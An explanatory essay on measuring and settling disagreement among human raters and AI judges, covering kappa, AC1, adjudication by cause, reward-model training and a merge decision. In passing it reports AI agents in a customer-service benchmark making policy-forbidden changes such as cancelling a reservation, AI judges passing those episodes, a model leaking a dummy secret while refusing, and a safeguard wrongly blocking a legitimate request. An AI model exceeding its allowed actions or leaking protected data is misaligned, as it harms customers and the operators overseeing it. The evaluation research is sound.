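Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If Ruth and Owen had each approved half of the changes and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gives an extreme example from a sample in which most proofs had failed. A grader that failed every proof without reading it would have matched the human pass-or-fail decision 71.5% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0.

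Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, by failing to rise when evaluators agree more often. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes two people who judged whether an AI agent had followed company policy in 120 customer-service conversations. They agreed on 65.0%. After meeting to align their criteria, they separately judged every conversation again and agreed on 74.2%, yet kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Both had become more likely to mark conversations as compliant, which raised the level of agreement expected by chance.

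Im therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which rose from 0.32 to 0.60. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the raters' average share of "yes" verdicts. For Ruth and Owen's 100 changes, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Kappa for the same verdicts is 0.44, so a team should publish the four underlying counts alongside any coefficient.

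Neither coefficient measures accuracy. If Ruth and Owen both assume that a rewritten refund test is harmless, they will agree about every change that contains one, and each shared mistake will raise their score. A decent overall score can also hide failure on the rare cases that matter most. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) compared an AI judge's labels for 54 model outputs with Reynolds's own. The judge matched 72.2% of the labels for safety risk, but always choosing the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The judge did not correctly label any of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky.

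### Recording the evidence behind each verdict

Raters can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how AI models behave under pressure, for example when a user pushes them to abandon an honest assessment. To validate their AI judge, they had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the people's average scores.

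Petrova and Burden also asked which listed criteria each conversation had met. They compared the answers using a measure called F1, which is 1 when two sets of choices match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. F1 between the judge and the majority of people was 0.69 for signs of good behaviour and 0.11 for signs of bad behaviour. Vague criteria or a confusing form might explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who fixed the faults the judge cited could miss the ones people saw.

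Deschepper (2026) reports that human experts rating AI-written clinical letters agreed closely on an overall score but less on individual items.

Before any discussion, raters should separately record their verdicts, along with the criterion each verdict concerns and the passages behind it. It also helps to decide beforehand what evidence a good answer would need. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that look things up on websites. An agent recommending a sofa for occasional guests should have seen that it converts to a bed and fits a small room. Two people independently listed the required evidence for 50 tasks, and a third person found that the lists matched for 48. This suggests that people can agree on what evidence an answer needs even if they might disagree about whether the answer is good.

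Nam and colleagues also compared two ways of using an AI judge on the same recordings. The judge agreed with human raters 58% to 72% of the time when it worked directly from screenshots, and 89% to 97% of the time when it first wrote out the evidence visible in them. Writing out the evidence can lose information, however. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's written evidence left out the relevant visual details. Raters should therefore make sure that whoever settles a dispute has access to the original material.

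### Sorting disputes by cause

Reynolds proposes adjudicating in two stages. In the first, evaluators record a separate label for each criterion, with no pressure to agree. In the second, an adjudicator assigns the disagreement to one of four sources:

- an error in applying the labels or following the protocol;
- missing context, or context that only some evaluators had;
- a defect in the item, such as ambiguous wording;
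- a conflict between criteria, or a category or policy with unclear boundaries.

The item receives a final label only after this, along with a record of how the adjudicator reached it. If nobody can settle an item, it stays in the dataset as an ambiguous case. Reynolds has published this plan but has not yet run the human adjudication, so no results show whether it produces better labels.

The plan treats disagreement as evidence about the item or the procedure, and it has no separate place for differences of values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) does include them, alongside mistakes in carrying out the task and ambiguous policies. Combining the two lists gives a team five causes to look for:

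| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A rater withdraws her verdict on seeing the passage | Correct the label and keep the original |
| Missing context | The raters agree once they have the same material | Add the material and regrade |
| Unclear policy | They agree on what the AI did but interpret the rule differently | Clarify the rule and regrade the items it affects |
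| Conflicting criteria | Each verdict is right by a different criterion | Record a verdict for each criterion |
| Difference of values | They understand each other and still disagree about what matters | Keep the spread of verdicts |

Supplying missing context is a good first step in settling disagreements. In HealthBench, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing as when it had no marked uncertainty. That would raise a hypothetical disagreement rate of 20% to 39%. Disagreement was no more common where medicine itself had no settled answer. But missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing them would leave most disputes unresolved.

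For Im's two raters, for example, the policy was unclear about whether an agent should count as compliant if it breaks a rule and then corrects itself before the conversation ends. Rereading the transcript could not have answered that question, because both raters could see what the agent had done. They decided to judge compliance by the final state, so such an agent counted as compliant.

In one of Reynolds's tests, two criteria gave different results. A model refused to reveal the dummy secret "ALPHA-000" but repeated it while explaining its refusal. A single pass-or-fail label would have to ignore either the refusal or the leak. If one rater looked at the refusal and another at the leak, they would seem to disagree.

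Another item gave models two conflicting instructions about which colour to output, then a third to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds had expected the models to point out the ambiguity, but two answered "blue" and one answered "green", which suggested the item might be flawed. Reynolds still left the expected answer unchanged and referred it to future adjudicators who would not see the models' responses. When a dispute exposes a bad rule, a company can take the same precaution by having someone who has not seen the disputed change rewrite the rule.

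Differences in values are the hardest to identify, because careless mistakes can produce the same pattern of votes. If three raters share all their values but each independently misreads 10% of items, they will split 2–1 on 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 27% of items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that three raters per post are too few to distinguish differences in values from mistakes. The team can ask the same people to grade some disputed items again after a few weeks. Someone who made a mistake the first time will often change her answer, but someone who weighs harms differently probably won't.

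Policy and values can also be hard to separate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* gives the example of a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Raters could ask for a clearer rule, but whoever clarified it would have to choose between competing ideas of equality.

### Adjudicating what the evidence can settle

Once the team has set aside disputes about policy and values, someone can re-examine the evidence in the remaining disputes. Im's raters disagreed about at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations. They met to settle these disputes from the transcripts and wrote a justification for each decision. They settled every case, although the rules allowed them to leave cases unresolved. The raters were Im and a colleague, so the labels would be more convincing if an outside rater had confirmed them.

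Adjudication can strongly favour one side when questions have objectively correct answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap AI judge, JEV, with the much more expensive GPT-6. Human adjudicators examined 69 disputed items from a benchmark of such questions, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 items and with JEV on one.

Grayzel had a panel of three cheap AI judges grade 1,000 proofs of math olympiad problems. The panel passed a proof only if all three judges did. It disagreed with a human expert on 121 proofs, passing 45 that the expert failed and failing 76 that the expert passed.

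To find out who was right, Grayzel gave 40 of the disputed proofs to GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, without showing it the earlier grades. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18, a split that chance could easily produce. Its explanations often depended on a specific question of standards, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it. When such a question is unsettled, another grader has to choose a standard too, and so adds one more vote to the dispute. The team would do better to decide the question once and apply the answer to every proof.

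Many of the disputes also arose because the humans and the judges used different grading scales. The human experts graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that only the judges passed, 32 had human grades of 4 or 5. A judge that thought such a proof mostly right had to round down to 1 or up to 6, and rounding up turned a fail into a pass. In the table of causes, this would count as an unclear or badly designed rule, and more expert readers would not fix it.

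A team cannot adjudicate everything, so it also needs a way to choose what to adjudicate. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdicts when they had high confidence scores and sent the other items to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this method sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 for every pair, at 41% of the cost. A team could similarly send low-confidence verdicts to people. But JEV's confidence was a less reliable guide when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, so the team should also recheck some high-confidence verdicts.

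### A check of the record and an AI judge

For some disputes, a record of what the AI did is more useful than another reader. Im's human labels were part of a larger study of this, which used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated customers' requests to an airline and a retailer. Two AI models worked through 90 tasks under several conditions, producing 2,160 conversations. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it to, and the conversation ended politely.

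Im compared several ways of grading the episodes. The benchmark's native scoring checks the final database and the agent's actions against an answer key. An AI judge reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions, with or without the policy document. Im's simplest check tests only whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. This check and the native scoring both failed the episode with the cancelled reservation, while the AI judge passed it.

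The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of those that native scoring passed. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07, which means the judge and native scoring agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

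Native scoring was the most accurate when checked against the human labels. It agreed with them 81.8% of the time on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, compared with 76.6% for the simple check and 58.4% for the judge. For these figures, Im weighted the 120 labelled episodes to represent all 2,160.

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent had made a change that policy forbade. The judge passed all 11 in the main experiment and 10 when it could read the full transcript. With the policy document it passed all 11 either way. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught more of them but created another problem:

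| Evaluator, with the full record | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check of the record | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The simple check was bound to get a perfect score on the forbidden changes, because it fails every change that the task did not call for, and Im counted only those changes as forbidden. It also had information that the judge lacked, because someone had specified in advance whether each task called for a change. Its low rate of false alarms is stronger evidence in its favour.

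The check also missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but got the content or the timing wrong. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong order passes the check.

Neither the AI judges nor the other methods could reliably tell whether an agent had followed policy as a whole. None did better than a rule that marks every episode compliant, which would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time. The human raters also agreed least about policy at first. Checking the record works best for narrow questions whose answers leave a trace, such as whether the agent cancelled the reservation.

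Im also tested safeguards that examined evidence before allowing a change, and found that they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. These safeguards also depend on receiving the right evidence. In one retail episode, a safeguard rejected a legitimate request five times because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was 950 characters into a message in the record, but the safeguard received only the first 800.

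Ruth and Owen's company could use a script to flag any change in which the agent edited an existing test. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the edit was harmless, but they could not approve the change without knowing that a test had been edited.

### When an AI judge seems to match people who disagree

A team that wants to replace some of its raters with an AI judge usually compares the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of the human ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can make the judge look better than it is when people disagree.

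Suppose three people rate a summary of some code 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and an AI rates it 3. The AI matches the median exactly, while the people differ from one another by an average of 1.33 points. But a program that gave every summary a 3 without reading it would have done just as well here, so the result doesn't show that the AI is the better judge.

Part of the problem is that the AI is compared with the median of the human ratings, in which individual errors partly cancel out, while each person is compared with other individuals. He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by comparing each human rater with the median of the rest. They re-examined three published sets of ratings, covering summaries of code, programmers' descriptions of their changes, and the readability of code. In each set, the AI judge that had done best in the original study scored below the human raters overall.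 Three newer models did not consistently improve on these judges.

Selecting the items on which people disagree most introduces a second bias, which a fairer median does not remove. These are the items on which those people's errors were largest, so any rater whose ratings weren't used in the selection has an advantage. To measure this advantage, He and colleagues put a human rater in the AI's place and selected items by the other people's disagreement. On disputed code summaries, this reproduced the apparent advantage that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging their content.

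Disputed items are too common to ignore. In one dataset, six people rated each message about a code change from 0 to 4, and for nearly half of the messages the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. A team should report an AI judge's performance on disputed and undisputed items separately, alongside that of a human rater in the same position.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether an AI can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, and checks whether the AI represents the group at least as well as a randomly chosen member does. On nine of ten datasets, at least one AI model passed. Passing shows that the AI can stand in for these raters. If the raters share a mistake, an AI that also makes it is more likely to pass.

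### What disputed labels do in training

A wrong label in a report misleads the people who read it. A wrong label in training data can affect every answer a system gives. Many developers train AI assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. In a common version, the reward model predicts that

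P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. If the developer trains on all 100 votes, the best fit for this pair is a 0.6 probability that A is preferred, which requires a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the best fit is a probability of 1, the same as for a unanimous vote, and training keeps widening the gap until something else limits it.

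Keeping all the votes makes the reward model's confidence more accurate, but may do little to help the 40 people who prefer B. An assistant trained only to maximise the reward model's score will give everyone A, whether the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.41 or 4. If the 40 misread the answers, that is the right result. If they were beginners who wanted a simpler explanation, the developer should give the reward model information about who is asking. If they objected to A on moral grounds, the developer has to decide whose view the assistant will follow, or train it to present both. The votes alone don't show why people disagreed, so the developer needs to sort the disagreements by cause before training on them.

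There is little direct evidence about how much harm majority labels do in preference training. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that majority labels made models overconfident at the disputed boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. Its authors suspect that reward models have the same problem, but call this a hypothesis because they studied only one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. *PluriHarms* (2026), on judgements of AI harm, describes a growing body of work that models raters' disagreement instead of averaging it away.

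### Storing how the team reached each label

Anyone who later uses a label should be able to tell whether the raters agreed from the start, changed their minds or never agreed. For the disputed payment change, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | Ruth 0.8, Owen 0.2 |
| Evidence cited | Both cite the rewritten refund test |
| Cause of the dispute | How often such rewrites hide a fault |
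| Rules in force | Review policy, version 3 |
| Adjudication | None yet, pending a count of past cases |
| Final label | Unresolved |

Im kept the original labels as well as the adjudicated ones, and could therefore test how much the results depended on adjudication. The main conclusions held when Im left out all 80 labels that the raters had settled in their meeting, except on policy compliance, where the ranking of the evaluators changed. Im therefore draws no conclusion about which evaluator was best at judging policy compliance.

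The record should also separate what raters saw from their explanation of it. Reynolds plans to store what went wrong, where, why, and how strong the evidence for that explanation is. In the test with two conflicting colours, Reynolds had first recorded the models' answers as failures of capability. But a model that picks one reading of an ambiguous instruction may have been able to notice the other. Other raters can verify that a model "answered blue without asking", and they can leave the explanation open until there is better evidence.

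### Whether to approve a disputed change

The release manager cannot merge an unresolved label. Suppose that merging an unsafe change costs the company $10,000 and rejecting a safe one costs $1,000, so that wrongly approving is ten times as expensive as wrongly rejecting. If p is the probability that the change is safe, approving costs an average of (1 − p) × $10,000 and rejecting costs p × $1,000. Approving is cheaper only if

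p > 10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000) = 10/11, or about 0.91

If either reviewer read the log correctly, the Equal Weight, Right Reasons and Total Evidence Views would ordinarily all support a figure from 0.2 to 0.8. Even Ruth's 0.8 is too low to merge the change, so the manager can decide not to merge it yet without deciding which view is right.

Evidence that both reviewers overlooked could still justify approval. In the earlier case, where they had ignored a base rate of nine safe changes in ten, the manager's confidence that the change was safe was 0.9, just below the threshold for merging. With a base rate of 19 in 20, it would be 0.95, and the manager could merge.

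The choice of view affects whether a further check is worth running. If a check is right 95% of the time for both safe and unsafe changes, and its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, then a pass raises the odds that the change is safe by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

| Credence before the check | Credence if the change passes | Average cost of rejecting now | Average cost after using the check | Most the check is worth |
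|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | $800 | $140 | $660 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | $500 | $275 | $225 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

At 0.2, the check is worth nothing because the manager would reject the change even if it passed the check. If Owen's reading is correct and he may stand by it, the company should reject the change without paying for the check. A manager who has only the two verdicts and no reason to favour either reviewer is at 0.5 and should pay up to $225 for the check.

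The check must also be strong enough that a pass multiplies the manager's odds, starting from a probability of 0.5, by more than 10. Approval from an AI review tool that is right 90% of the time would multiply them by 9, raising the manager's confidence only to 0.9. A third person reading the same log might share the reviewers' mistakes, in which case their approval would add even less. Running the new refund code on test payments would be a better use of the money, because it could expose a fault that the rewritten test no longer catches.
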